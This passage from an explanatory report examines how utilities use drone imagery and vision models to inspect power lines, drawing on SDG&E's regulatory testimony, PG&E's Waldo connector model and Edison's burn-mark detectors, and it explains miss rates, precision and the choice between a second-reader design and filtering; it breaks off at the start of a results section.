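# Safety assurance for machine learning in electric grid inspection and maintenance

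## How grid inspection works and where vision models enter

Utilities routinely inspect the poles, towers, wires and substations that deliver electricity so they can repair damage before a part fails, which can cut off power, injure someone or start a fire. The United States has more than 180 million power poles, 5.5 million miles of local distribution line and 240,000 miles of high-voltage transmission line, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Drones for Maintenance Inspections*. Many utilities now photograph this equipment with drones, and some run the pictures through vision models, which are programs trained on labeled photographs to pick out objects or damage in new ones. The central question is how much of an inspection a utility can hand to such a model, and on what evidence.

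A model's false alarms are much less serious than the defects it misses. If it flags a sound insulator, someone reviews a photograph for a few minutes or, at worst, a crew makes a wasted trip. If it misses a cracked one, the insulator stays on the line until the next inspection, possibly years later, or until it breaks. In *Errata Supplemental Testimony of Jennifer Kaminsky*, Kaminsky (2026), who manages electric assets at San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E), estimates what such damage could cost. The company simulated wildfires at places where its drone inspections had found high-priority damage. The simulated fires cost about $829 million on average and more than $5 billion at some locations. The entire drone program cost about $350 million from 2019 to 2023.

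Those simulations assumed extreme fire weather and 24 hours without firefighting, and SDG&E was asking its regulator to approve the program's costs. The $829 million figure therefore applies only to a missed defect that starts a fire under those conditions, and most missed defects start no fire. But if even one miss in 100,000 led to such a fire, the expected cost per miss would be roughly $8,000, far more than the cost of a second look at a photograph.

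### One pole, from flight plan to closed tag

California's utility regulator has mapped the land with raised wildfire risk as the High Fire Threat District, where tier 3 is more dangerous than tier 2. SDG&E's process for inspecting a wooden pole there starts with a flight plan. Staff choose the poles, check the airspace, get permission from landowners and warn residents. On military land, a base commander must review the photographs before anyone may upload them.

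A pilot then flies around the pole and takes pictures from set positions. SDG&E first asked for about 40 images per pole, from three heights. For the tier 2 flights that began in 2021, it replaced the shots from below the wires with a picture from the ground and needed only about 20 images.

Next, a qualified electrical worker examines the pictures. In 2019 and 2020, SDG&E did this as a desktop review, with the worker viewing the photographs on a screen. From 2021, the worker went out with the pilot and inspected the pole both directly and in the photographs, which allowed the worker to report emergencies sooner and make small repairs, such as replacing a sign, on the spot.

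An inspector who finds damage enters a code for the condition and attaches photographs. The company's work system then generates a maintenance notification, or tag, which records the defect and a deadline for repair. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of northern and central California, grades its tags A, X, B, E and F, from most to least urgent. Its inspectors use an illustrated manual, called a job aid, that shows which conditions need a tag and what grade to give them.

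Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026) describes how the inspection manual changed between its 2025 and 2026 editions. A shipping lock left in place on a working transformer, which inspectors previously did not have to tag, now requires an X tag because it disables the transformer's internal fault device and prevents venting. The permitted slack in a down guy, a cable that braces the pole, fell from three feet to two inches. A model trained on tags written under the older edition would still classify equipment by the old rules.

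State rules set their own severity levels. A level 1 defect poses an immediate risk with a high potential impact on safety or reliability. A utility has six months to repair a level 2 fire hazard in tier 3 and twelve months in tier 2. If the pole has a level 1 defect, SDG&E's inspector contacts the construction supervisor from the field and may have to stay until a crew has made the pole safe. Otherwise the tag goes into a queue. Engineers design the repair, staff arrange permits and outages, a crew does the work, and someone checks the job and the records before closing the tag.

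A tag can also be cancelled. PG&E's review teams examined 268,702 tags in 2025 and cancelled 37,309, about 14 percent. For four out of five cancelled tags, the recorded reason was that no existing condition called for the work.

Repairs accounted for about 70 percent of the direct cost of SDG&E's drone program, and inspections for 21 percent. Kaminsky told the regulator that inspections by themselves do not reduce risk. The same is true of vision models, because a correct flag reduces risk only if someone acts on it.

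### What inspectors look for

The conductor is the wire, usually a bundle of metal strands. Damage shows as broken or frayed strands and burn marks. A weakened conductor can break and fall while live. At PG&E, conductor failures account for about 10 percent of equipment-related outages but over 30 percent of reportable fires caused by equipment failure, a larger share than any other type of equipment.

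A splice joins two lengths of conductor. A poor splice can overheat or pull apart, and it often hangs in the middle of a span, far from the pole the drone was sent to photograph. Insulators hold the live wire away from the pole. Inspectors check them for chips, cracks, dirt and scorch marks left by arcs, because current leaking across a damaged insulator can trip the line or burn the wood. If the crossarm, the horizontal beam near the top of the pole, rots or splits, it can fall along with the wires it carries.

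A cutout is a fuse holder that disconnects a transformer or a branch line when too much current flows. Its body may crack, or a liquid-filled fuse may run low on liquid. One common design, the expulsion fuse, throws out burning material even when it works correctly, so utilities want to know where these fuses are even if they show no damage.

The transformer lowers the voltage for customers, and the signs of trouble are leaking oil, a missing lid or a damaged tank. Leaking and broken transformers made up 34 percent of the A tags from PG&E's aerial inspections in 2025. Filsinger Energy Partners noted that PG&E does not run diagnostic tests such as dissolved gas analysis on its overhead transformers. Internal decay therefore goes undetected until it becomes visible from outside, however good the image model is.

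### What each method can show

No single method shows all of this damage. The comparison below draws mostly on Kaminsky's testimony and on *Deep Learning in Automated Power Line Inspection*, a research review by Faisal, Mecheter and colleagues (2025).

| Method | What it shows | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ground patrol, on foot or from a vehicle | Leaning poles, broken crossarms, low wires | Small damage and anything on top of the pole |
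| Detailed ground inspection | Pole, attachments and wires at length, often with binoculars; some equipment opened or tested | Upper surfaces; poles on steep or overgrown land |
| Drone with ordinary camera | Pole tops, insulators, loose hardware, from above and close by | Heat, internal decay, and mid-span damage outside the flight plan |
| Helicopter | Long lines and remote towers, quickly | Fine detail |
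| Camera vehicle or robot on the ground | Roadside equipment | Upper surfaces; lines away from roads |
| Robot that travels along the wire | The conductor, in close detail | Anything beyond an obstacle it cannot pass; it is slow |
| Thermal camera | Hot connections, overloaded equipment | Cracks, rot and missing parts that give off no heat |

SDG&E's paired photographs show the benefit of drones more clearly than the table does. They include a hollow pole top, a damaged crossarm and a bolt working loose, each beside a view from below with no visible damage. But SDG&E's drone inspections cost an average of $662 per pole between 2019 and 2023, compared with $18 for a detailed inspection and $3 for a patrol. The average for drones had fallen to $486 by 2023. PG&E found that helicopters produced worse pictures than drones at a higher unit cost.

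Drones also have limits. A typical inspection model flies for up to about 40 minutes on a charge. SDG&E looked into taking thermal and ordinary pictures on one flight, but its drone could not carry both cameras. No camera can reveal decay inside a pole that looks sound, so contractors check for it by drilling into the wood and digging around the base.

The flight plan also limits a drone inspection, because neither a person nor a model can find defects in places the drone did not photograph. In a 2025 pilot, PG&E photographed the wires between transmission structures at intervals of about 50 feet, in enough detail to show single strands. Inspectors wrote 85 tags across 1,550 spans for conditions that earlier inspections had not identified. Seven were A tags, six of them for mid-span damage. Inspectors also counted 2,044 splices where regular drone inspections had found 774.

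### What a vision model puts out

The vision models used in this work are usually detectors. A detector takes in a photograph and returns a list of entries, each with a box (a rectangle around part of the image), a class, such as "insulator" or "broken insulator", and a score, normally between 0 and 1. The utility or the software vendor sets a threshold, say 0.5, and the program drops every entry that scores below it. The remaining entries are the flags that a person may see. A score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance of being right only if engineers have calibrated the scores on pictures like the ones the model now receives.

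When a vision model lists no defects in an image of a pole, the pole may be sound, or glare or a branch may have hidden the damage. A utility can ask for a model that can abstain by flagging images it cannot assess, so that a person reviews them.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more problems. A 2022 study that SDG&E attached to Kaminsky's testimony shows this, although its model used pole records (age, elevation, days since the last inspection) instead of photographs. The analysts applied the model to poles that no drone had yet inspected and estimated how many fire-related problems it would catch. At a threshold of 0.1, it selected 22,116 poles, caught 4,005 problems and missed 2,699. At 0.5, it selected 659 poles, caught 454 problems and missed 6,250. Inspectors would find problems on about seven in ten poles on the shorter list, compared with fewer than two in ten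 on the longer one, but the shorter list would leave out 93 percent of the problems.

The utility also has to choose how to turn flags on photos into a decision about each pole. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1 percent of photos of sound equipment, and a person reviews any pole with at least one flag among its 20 photos. If the errors were independent, a person would review about 18 percent of sound poles. Photos of the same pole overlap, so the real figure would differ, but the error rate per photo can still be a poor guide to how many poles people have to review.

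Models also do two different jobs, which Faisal and colleagues call component detection and fault diagnosis. Component detection, or asset recognition, identifies what is on the pole. Fault diagnosis, or defect detection, determines whether anything is wrong with it. Some systems do the two in sequence, finding each insulator and then classifying it as good or faulty, while many others look for faults directly. A system that works in sequence can miss a fault at either step, so if the first step finds 95 percent of insulators and the second recognizes 90 percent of the broken ones among them, the system catches about 86 percent of broken insulators.

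Asset recognition is easier to check than defect detection, because a porcelain arrester (a device that protects equipment from voltage surges) is porcelain whatever its condition. SDG&E's models located about 2,500 of these in tier 3, which helped engineers plan replacements. PG&E's Waldo model looks for types of wire connector that have caused fires, and has marked about 160,000 locations as having high-risk connectors. Defect detection depends more on judgment about how bad a crack is, and on rules that change, as the rule on the shipping lock did. Idaho National Laboratory adds that the industry has no standard list of defects or standard format for model outputs, so one company's "damaged crossarm" label may not match another's.

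PG&E is testing both jobs in a research project called EPIC 4.22, which has already tried about 230 models from 14 vendors. The company says the models would support human inspectors, perhaps by preparing images for them or deciding which ones they see first. SDG&E is further along, with more than 90 models in operation, and uses damage detectors to check for anything its inspectors missed.

### Counting the errors

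Suppose a model examines 1,000 poles, and 10 of them have a given defect.

| | Model flags the pole | Model does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of poles with the defect, here 1 percent. Recall is the share of defective poles that the model flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80 percent, and the miss rate is the other 20 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound poles that the model flags, here 99 out of 990, or 10 percent. Precision is the share of flagged poles that are defective, here 8 out of 107, or about 7 percent.

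Precision this low results largely from the rarity of the defect and does not by itself mean the model is bad. If 500 of the 1,000 poles were defective, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 89 percent. High precision, in turn, does not prove that a model misses few defects. In PG&E's tests, Waldo reached a precision between 79 and 94 percent on the three riskiest connector types. PG&E can use those figures to judge how far to trust a flag, but not to determine how many of these connectors Waldo failed to flag.

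Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is an even worse guide to rare defects. The model in the table scores 89.9 percent, but a model that never flagged anything would score 99 percent. SDG&E says its image models identify twenty types of damage with over 85 percent accuracy, but that figure does not give the miss rate for any type.

Even a figure labeled "recall" may not measure the share of defects a model finds. The 2022 study reported a "weighted recall" of 88.94 percent and described it as the share of real findings that the model predicted. But weighted recall averages the recall for sound poles and the recall for defective poles in proportion to their numbers, so it always equals accuracy. In the table above, weighted recall is 89.9 percent, while recall on the defective poles is 80 percent.

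In practice a utility has a find rate rather than the whole table. The find rate is the number of defects recorded divided by the number of structures inspected. If the utility's inspectors also caught 8 of the 10 defects, the find rate would be 0.8 percent and the other two defects would go unrecorded. The utility can learn how many defects are among the 893 unflagged poles only by having someone examine unflagged poles.

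Utilities and safety engineers disagree about what to do in the meantime. Some think a qualified inspector should judge every structure, with the model as a second reader that checks the images afterward. Others would use the model to choose what people look at, either by sorting, which puts the most suspicious images first, or by filtering, which hides unflagged images from people entirely. Still others think nobody should rely on a model for any of this until the utility has a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for that particular use.

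## The case for an inspector judging every structure, with the model as a check

The most cautious way to use a vision model is to let it add findings but never remove them. A qualified person examines each structure and writes tags as if no model existed. The model then checks the same photographs, and a person looks again at anything it flags that the inspector did not record. A bad model wastes time under this rule, but it does not hide defects, because the inspector has already examined every structure.

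Using the model only as a check greatly reduces the evidence a utility needs before it starts. Suppose a model recognizes only half of all broken insulators. If inspectors saw only the photographs it flagged, they would miss the other half. When inspectors judge every structure themselves, the utility still finds everything they would have found without the model, plus some of the broken insulators they overlooked. The utility needs to know roughly how many false alarms to staff for, but it can begin without knowing the model's miss rate. It can then start to measure that rate from the defects that inspectors find and the model fails to flag.

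In *Supplemental Rebuttal Testimony of Jennifer Kaminsky*, Kaminsky (2026) also argues on behalf of SDG&E that inspectors contribute judgment. An inspector considers the load on the pole, its surroundings and how that equipment tends to fail in order to separate cosmetic damage from damage that needs repair. A detector is limited to the classes in its training data. SDG&E's models covered twenty types of damage in early 2023, and an inspector can also report damage outside those types.

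This argument assumes that inspectors stay as careful as they were before. If they become less careful because they expect the model to catch their mistakes, a form of automation bias, the two together could perform worse than an inspector working alone.

### How SDG&E built its second reader

SDG&E asked for bids on image-analysis software in late 2018 and found that no vendor had a finished product. A pilot project the next year indicated that the technology could work, but only with many more photographs with the equipment and damage labeled. The drone program, which began in 2019, supplied these photographs. Qualified workers reviewed photographs of about 39,000 poles in tier 3, and their findings became the training data. According to Amazon, whose cloud service runs the models, experienced line workers also graded the condition of equipment for the training set, and the system sends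 ambiguous images to a person.

The company had more than 30 models by the end of 2020. In June 2021, as flights moved to tier 2, it began using the damage detectors as a second reader. Kaminsky reports more than 75 models at the end of 2022, but *Errata Supplemental Workpapers of Jennifer Kaminsky* (Kaminsky, 2026) gives more than 60 for the same date. By then the models had rechecked over 65,000 inspections. More than 90 models are now in operation.

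SDG&E now follows the cautious design only partly. Between 2019 and 2022 it used drones to inspect nearly every pole in its fire-risk areas. Since 2023 it has inspected only a selection by drone, at first about 15 percent of those poles a year. It selects them using a risk model whose inputs include the damage that vision models predicted from older photographs. SDG&E's *Risk-Informed Drone Inspection Program* gives the current number as about 13,000 poles a year and confirms that qualified electrical workers view the photographs. So a person still judges every pole that a drone visits, but model outputs help determine which poles those are. The rest still get a yearly patrol and a detailed ground inspection every five years.

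In 2025 SDG&E asked to cut its yearly target from 13,500 drone inspections to 6,500. California's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, which oversees utilities' wildfire plans, refused. It said that drone inspections found problems at a much higher rate than detailed ground inspections and that the cut would probably leave risks undiscovered.

### What the inspectors found

Kaminsky's figures for fire and safety problems support that reasoning. The drone results appear in two forms below because one pole can have several problems.

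| Year | Drone: problems per 100 poles | Drone: poles with at least one | Detailed ground inspection: poles with at least one | Drone inspection cost per pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 35 | 11% | 3.1% | $1,281 |
| 2020 | 30 | 20% | 3.3% | $652 |
| 2021 | 38 | 28% | 2.5% | $678 |
| 2022 | 35 | 25% | 2.5% | $510 |
| 2023 | 49 | 28% | 3.1% | $486 |

By this count, drone inspections found poles with problems three to eleven times as often as ground inspections did. The 2022 study attached to the same testimony found a much smaller gap. It compared 69,130 drone inspections with 55,964 detailed ground inspections from late 2019 through 2021, and found wildfire-related problems in 20.78 percent of the drone inspections and 10.38 percent of the ground inspections. The drone figures roughly agree, but the study's ground figure is more than three times the table's. Kaminsky does not explain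 the difference, though the two counts may use different lists of conditions. The safer reading is that drones found problems at least twice as often.

Even that ratio does not isolate the effect of the camera. From 2021, the "drone" result includes what the worker beside the pilot saw from the ground. In 2023, SDG&E chose poles for drone flights because they were high-risk. Neither comparison tests the two methods on the same poles at the same time, although SDG&E ran the programs separately so that one inspector's findings would not influence another's.

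The severe findings are harder to dismiss. Across 101,602 drone inspections, inspectors recorded 365 emergencies, or about one for every 280 poles, along with more than 32,000 moderate problems. Of the emergencies, 113 were in tier 3 in 2019 and 2020, 226 were in tier 2 and nearby high-risk areas in 2021 and 2022, and 26 were in 2023. Drone inspections had found 216 emergencies when California's Public Advocates Office, which represents utility customers, asked SDG&E in 2023 what it had learned from them about its other inspections. According to Kaminsky, SDG&E changed its ground program by setting up a dedicated team of inspectors who do not also build or repair the lines, giving them more training, and improving their software.

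Kaminsky adds that the drone program found emergencies about 29 months earlier than ground inspections would have, but she doesn't explain how she got that figure. Detailed ground inspections come every five years, so a drone that arrived at a random point in the cycle would be 30 months early on average. The figure may therefore reflect mostly the inspection schedule, and it holds only if the next ground inspection would have caught the defect. That seems true for some defects. In tier 3, ordinary inspections in 2021 found 62 percent fewer issues after the drone inspections, even though inspectors visited 20 percent more poles, so the drones had evidently found many of the same defects first. But a ground inspector might never have seen the hollow pole tops in SDG&E's photographs, and for those defects the 29-month figure understates the benefit.

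### What the models added

People made these findings, so the find rates and the emergencies are evidence for close-up photographs and qualified inspectors. The results would be much the same if SDG&E had never trained a model.

Kaminsky gives the models' accuracy as "over 85%." That figure pools all types of damage, so it can hide a complete failure on one of them. If a test set of 1,000 damaged parts contained 10 frayed conductors, a model could miss all 10 and lose only one percentage point of accuracy. To judge the models as a second reader, a regulator would need their recall for each type of damage and the number of examples used to measure it. Kaminsky reports neither, and does not describe how the company chose its test images.

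It would be more useful to know how many tags exist because a model flagged something an inspector had missed. SDG&E must have found such cases while rechecking 65,000 inspections, since that was the purpose of the work, but neither the April testimony nor the May rebuttal gives the count. Developing and running the models cost $21.7 million in direct spending from 2019 to 2023. If they caught 1,000 defects that inspectors had missed, that would be about $22,000 per defect, which could be a bargain if many were serious, but if they caught 20, it would be over $1 million per defect.

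The lack of a number is not evidence that the models found little. SDG&E was defending the cost of a whole drone program, and most of that cost was for repairs. Nobody had required it to report on the models separately. Still, a company asking customers to pay for models to check inspectors' work would have good reason to publish an impressive count if it had one.

### How many defects both readers miss

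In principle, a second reader can help a great deal. Suppose an inspector and a model each miss 10 percent of defects. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same defect only 1 percent of the time (10 percent of 10 percent), so the model would catch nine out of ten defects that the inspector misses.

But errors are rarely independent, since a crack that is hard for a person to see is often hard for a model too. Let p be the inspector's miss rate and m the model's. Their errors have a covariance equal to the joint miss rate minus p × m. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(p(1 − p)) and √(m(1 − m)), gives the correlation, r. Rearranged, this becomes:

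joint miss rate = p × m + r × √(p(1 − p) × m(1 − m))

With both miss rates at 10 percent, the formula reduces to 1 percent plus 9 percent times r. For 1,000 real defects, of which the inspector misses 100, the results are:

| Correlation of errors | Missed by both | Recovered by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate is 5.5 percent, more than five times the 1 percent obtained by multiplying the two miss rates. The model still catches 45 defects that the inspector missed, which is well worth having.

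SDG&E has not published the correlation between inspector and model errors, but there are reasons to expect it to be high. Inspector and model often work from the same photographs, so glare or a badly aimed shot affects both. The model also learned from inspectors' labels. If inspectors habitually overlook a certain kind of loose connection, they label it as sound, and the model learns to overlook it too.

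Some rechecks may have been even weaker because they used images the models had been trained on. SDG&E's drones made about 49,000 inspections in 2021 and 2022, but its models had rechecked more than 65,000 by the end of 2022. At least 16,000 of those must therefore date from 2019 and 2020, when the company was collecting the photographs and labels that trained its first models. A model that checks its own training images tends to reproduce the labels it was given, including the mistakes. Kaminsky does not mention whether SDG&E excluded training images from the rechecks.

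The move to field inspections in 2021 probably helped, because a worker at the pole can see things the photographs do not show and so will make somewhat different errors from the model.

The missing count of added defects would also let SDG&E estimate how many defects its inspectors miss. Ecologists count fish the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch is marked. The utility would multiply the number of defects the inspector found by the number the model found, then divide by the number both found. In the independent case above, each finds 900 and both find 810, so the estimate is 1,000, the true total. With a correlation of 0.5, both find 855, and the estimate falls to 947. The inspector's miss rate would then appear to be 5 percent when it is 10. The method would still give a utility a lower limit on its misses, which it can't get from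 a find rate.

### The dispute over cost and value

SDG&E's customers will pay for the drone program if the California Public Utilities Commission finds the spending reasonable. The commission approved most of the company's other inspection costs for 2019 to 2022 but postponed deciding on the drone costs and asked for more detailed testimony. The Protect Our Communities Foundation, which opposes the request, wrote in its comments that an earlier draft of the commission's ruling "appropriately rejects almost all drone costs."

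Bill Powers, an engineer who testified for the foundation in April 2026, accepts that drones are useful. As Kaminsky quotes him in her May rebuttal, he objects to a separate, expensive program when inspectors could carry drones as "supplemental field tools." He points to two small northern California utilities that use drones in their inspections, Trinity Public Utilities District and Plumas-Sierra Rural Electric Cooperative. He also suspects that SDG&E aims in the long term to replace qualified field workers with an automated system that requires heavy capital spending.

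Kaminsky denies any such aim. She says every drone inspection included a qualified worker, and people confirm a model's finding before any crew makes a repair. Spending on model development has also fallen sharply, with capital costs in 2025 below 1 percent of the total to date. She considers the small utilities a poor comparison because SDG&E had an average of 154 qualified workers doing detailed inspections each year, while Trinity has about 23 employees in all. Training SDG&E's inspectors as pilots would have required federal licenses, new aircraft and probably negotiations with the union, and would have taken them away from repairs.

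The comparison with Southern California Edison is less favorable to Kaminsky. *Exhibit of Jennifer Kaminsky* (Kaminsky, 2026), filed after the judges ordered more evidence on other utilities, includes Edison's own answers. Edison spent $44.6 million on about 180,000 aerial inspections in 2021 and $29.1 million on about 155,000 in 2022, or $248 and $188 each, compared with $678 and $510 at SDG&E. Kaminsky argues that the programs differ too much to compare, since Edison's figures cover a mix of aircraft and SDG&E paid to develop methods that others later borrowed. Both points are fair, but they may not account for a gap of this size. Edison has also combined its ground and drone inspections since 2023, often with one inspector doing both in a single visit. This is close to what Powers recommends, and Edison is much larger than Trinity.

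Powers put the cost of the 2023 drone program at 13.5 times that of other inspections. The ratio matches $486 for a drone inspection against $36 for a detailed inspection and a patrol together. Kaminsky objects that Powers left out the $34 inspections that the drones replaced in tier 3, and suggests about 5 times instead. Adding the $34 lowers the ratio only to about 7; it reaches 5 if the $28 infrared inspection is also included. None of these ratios includes the $21.7 million for the models, which comes to about $214 per pole across all drone inspections from 2019 to 2023, on top of the average $662.

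The two sides come closest on how many fires the program prevented. SDG&E claimed 45.9 avoided ignitions for 2019 to 2022 in an earlier filing. Kaminsky calls this a clerical error and gives 6.53, while Powers calculates about 4.6. Both numbers come from assumed failure rates, because prevented fires can't be observed.

According to the workpapers, the program cost about $225 million in total over those four years, including repairs. That is $34 million per avoided ignition using SDG&E's figure for ignitions avoided, and $49 million using Powers's. Most ignitions stay small, but SDG&E's simulated fires caused average losses of $829 million. The program would have paid for itself if one in 24 avoided ignitions would have become a fire like those, using SDG&E's figure, or one in 17 using Powers's. It looks defensible if a fair share of the ignitions would have come on days of extreme fire weather,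 and doubtful if nearly all would have come on ordinary days.

Kaminsky goes further and says she believes SDG&E would have had a catastrophic wildfire in the past five years without the drones. She cites the company's almost 20 years without one, but roughly two-thirds of that period predates the first drone inspection, so it is weak support for the program. Her better point is that Powers does not challenge the repairs. If the defects were real and needed fixing, the argument is about whether SDG&E could have found them more cheaply.

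This dispute doesn't settle whether using the model as a second reader was worth the price. Powers and Kaminsky both judge the models as part of a larger program, which Powers attacks as expensive and Kaminsky defends as successful, and the avoided ignitions are attributed to the drones and repairs together.

### The labor it does not save

Critics of second readers in general object that the design saves no work. Inspectors still look at everything, and then someone has to review the model's flags. If the model falsely flagged 18 percent of sound poles, as in the earlier example, a utility that inspected 10,000 sound poles a year from the air would have to recheck 1,800 of them needlessly. Qualified workers are scarce, as Kaminsky herself stresses when she explains why they should not spend their time flying drones.

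Reviewing images is a modest part of the cost of a drone inspection, so expense is a weaker objection to having an inspector judge every structure than it seems. In 2020 SDG&E paid its drone contractors a fixed $385 per pole, out of a total of $652. The other $267 covered the inspector's review along with safety staff, permits, customer notices and other support. Even a perfect model that replaced the reviewer would have saved only part of that $267.

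The case for having an inspector judge every structure weakens when a utility collects far more photographs than its workers can review. Inspectors in 2020 got through 20 to 25 poles a day, or about 800 to 1,000 images. Amazon reports that SDG&E's models can assess close to 16,000 images an hour, which would take an inspector three or four weeks. SDG&E planned to put cameras on three vehicles and eventually on many more of its fleet of 1,500, which would photograph the same poles repeatedly as drivers went about other jobs. No utility could have a qualified worker study all of those pictures. Kaminsky expects models to limit how many images from such sources a worker has to review, so for those extra photographs, at least, SDG&E's model would act as a filter instead of a second reader.

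## The case for letting the model choose what people look at

When cameras collect photographs faster than inspectors can view them, a utility can use a model to sort the photographs, so that inspectors see the most suspicious ones first, or to filter them, so that inspectors see only the ones it flags. If the model misses a cracked insulator, sorting delays its discovery, while filtering prevents its discovery until at least the next visit.

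Suppose a utility has a 30-day backlog of photographs, and its model flags a tenth of them and catches 80 percent of the defects. If inspectors review the photographs in random order, a defect waits 15 days on average. If they review the flagged photographs first, the defects the model caught wait 1.5 days on average and those it missed wait 16.5, so the overall average falls to 4.5 days. If they review only the flagged photographs, they finish in three days instead of 30, but they never see a fifth of the defects.

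Sorting needs little evidence to justify it, because a worthless model leaves the queue in roughly random order and the utility is no worse off. However, sorting saves no labor, while filtering saves a great deal. The utility has to know the model's miss rate for each kind of defect before relying on filtering.

The distinction holds only if inspectors reach the end of the queue. If new photographs arrive before the inspectors finish, or a manager moves the inspectors to other work, nobody sees the photographs at the bottom. The utility is then filtering photographs, perhaps without anyone having decided to do so.

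### Volume, speed and consistency

Southern California Edison plans to inspect 206,000 distribution structures in its high-fire-risk areas in 2026, according to its *Quarterly Notification Pursuant to Public Utilities Code Section 8389(a)(7)* (2026). It made 66,709 aerial inspections of such structures in the first quarter. A staff of 33 could view all 206,000 structures in a year if each person matched the top pace of SDG&E's desktop reviewers, 25 poles a day.

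The volume of photographs becomes a strong argument for using the model when visits are frequent. Monthly visits to the same structures would require about 400 reviewers, and weekly visits about 1,700. With 20 photographs per structure, a model running at the speed Amazon reports for SDG&E's would process the photographs from one round of visits in about eleven days.

Utilities have begun to buy equipment that would allow such visits. *SCE scales drone inspections to transform grid safety*, by the drone maker Skydio, puts Edison's fleet at more than 100 drones, with docked systems to follow. A dock lets a drone land and recharge without a pilot beside it. Certrec's *How Autonomous Drones and AI Are Reshaping Utility Inspection Programs* reports that American Electric Power's Ohio utility pairs autonomous flights with vision models, partly so that its existing staff can inspect more equipment.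 Certrec was describing a webinar that Skydio and another vendor sponsored, so both accounts come from or through vendors with a commercial interest.

Speed matters most for damage that is close to causing a failure. Filsinger Energy Partners reviewed a 2025 ignition in which a liquid-filled fuse failed 12 days after PG&E created a tag for it. With a sorted queue, an inspector might have seen the photograph sooner. But the inspector gave the fuse an E, the second-lowest grade, so even an earlier tag might still have been waiting for a crew when the fuse failed.

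Two inspectors may grade the same crossarm differently, whereas a fixed model with a fixed threshold treats the same photograph the same way every time. EPRI (2021), a research institute that works with utilities, called visual inspections "complex and subjective" in slides for a workshop on drones. A utility can also run a new model over old photographs. When PG&E cut the permitted slack in a down guy to two inches, its inspectors could apply the new limit only to poles they looked at from then on. A model trained on the new limit could also search the previous year's pictures, if they showed the slack clearly enough.

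EPRI's slides also said that inspection models "need to improve," and a consistent model repeats its errors. If a tired inspector overlooks a burn mark, a colleague may catch the next one like it, but a model that can't recognize that kind of mark will overlook it on every pole in the territory.

### Waldo and the search for connectors

PG&E built its Waldo model because it did not know where its riskiest connectors were. It uses at least 14 types of connector, and its equipment records did not map or classify them. In 2024, failed splices, clamps and connectors caused 5 of the 56 reportable ignitions in the High Fire Threat District on days of elevated fire danger, more than any other type of equipment. Three types of connector (Insulink, H-type and parallel groove) caused 17 ignitions between 2021 and 2024, or 65 percent of those PG&E traced to connectors.

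PG&E already had aerial photographs of its poles but decided that having people search them would take too long and cost too much. Waldo searches them instead. PG&E estimates that this saves 7,600 hours a year (about four full-time jobs) compared with having inspectors compile the same inventory.

About 630,000 poles in the High Fire Threat District do not have the brush around their base cleared every year. The roughly 160,000 locations Waldo has marked come from about 300,000 of these poles. PG&E is considering using these results to decide which poles to clear brush around, and it could also use them to decide where to put sensors. It plans to run Waldo on all its aerial inspections in the district in 2027.

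In this use, Waldo is a filter. Inspectors may have checked the same photographs for damage, but nobody searches the unflagged ones for connectors. If PG&E clears brush only where Waldo finds a risky connector, it will leave the brush around any pole where Waldo missed one.

Filtering is easy to defend here because the alternative was no search at all. PG&E learns something new from each correct flag, and if the model misses a connector, that pole is no worse off than before. This defense fails if people begin to treat unflagged poles as safe, for instance by moving money away from them.

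Filsinger Energy Partners gave no recall figure for Waldo, and the number of connectors it misses depends heavily on recall. Suppose 85 percent of the 160,000 flags are correct, a rate near the middle of the precision range from PG&E's tests. Waldo would then have found 136,000 risky locations. It would have missed about 15,000 others if its recall is 90 percent, and about 58,000 if its recall is 70 percent.

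PG&E could distinguish between these cases in a few days by looking at photographs of 200 unflagged poles, chosen at random. If each location is one pole, Waldo left about 140,000 poles unflagged. About 11 percent of them would have a risky connector in the first case and 42 percent in the second, a difference large enough for a sample of 200 to detect.

Looking for damage is harder, and PG&E is moving more slowly there. For its EPIC 4.22 research project, it heard from about 40 vendors and tested models from 14 of them in several stages on its own data. Some models identify equipment so PG&E can compare the photographs with its map records. Others look for conditions such as cracks, contamination and flashing (marks left by an electrical arc) on a sample of components. PG&E asked for proof-of-concept proposals in December 2025. In 2026 it planned to build a library of test cases, have experts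 validate the outputs and measure how the models perform in its workflow.

PG&E says the technology would "augment, not replace, human inspections." One use it is testing is sorting, or deciding which images people inspect first. But PG&E also lists as a benefit that skilled staff could spend more time on images that "truly need human judgment," which points toward filtering. If inspectors' hours are fixed, they will spend less time on the remaining images, and PG&E has not yet decided how much less.

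### Edison's burn-mark detectors

Varanasi and Yang, who both work at Southern California Edison, describe a more elaborate way of choosing images in *From Manual Patrols to Automated Detection* (2026). Their system searches aerial photographs for scorching, charring and ash on electrical structures. They started with a single image classifier trained to separate "charring" from "no charring." It recognized black charring well but did poorly on browned wood, ash and partial scorch marks, and each new burn pattern needed its own set of labeled examples.

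The replacement combines several narrow detectors with a multimodal language model, which is a general-purpose model that can interpret pictures as well as text. It works in seven steps:

1. Staff draw a random sample of photographs from many kinds of structure, to look for burn patterns they have not seen before.
2. The language model flags possible burn marks, without any training on this particular task.
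3. People check the language model's answers, and the confirmed ones become training data.
4. Specialized detectors, each trained on one visual pattern, examine the photographs. If any one of them scores above its own threshold, the system flags the image.
5. The system compares the images that the detectors ignored with those in which the language model was confident of a burn mark. Disagreements point to patterns that the detectors have not learned.
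6. For production use, the system replaces the any-detector rule with a weighted average of the detectors' scores, giving more weight to detectors whose past flags were more often right.
7. The recovered misses go back into the training data, and the cycle repeats.

The fourth step keeps misses low but produces more false alarms. If three detectors each falsely flagged 5 percent of clean images, and their errors were independent, together they would flag 14 percent. The weighted average in step six reduces false alarms, but it can also override a correct detector. Suppose the ash detector, the only one trained on ash, has a weight of 0.3 and gives an image a score of 0.95, while the scorching and charring detectors, with a combined weight of 0.7, both give it 0.05. The average is 0.32, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject the image.

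Varanasi and Yang's results show the same trade-off:

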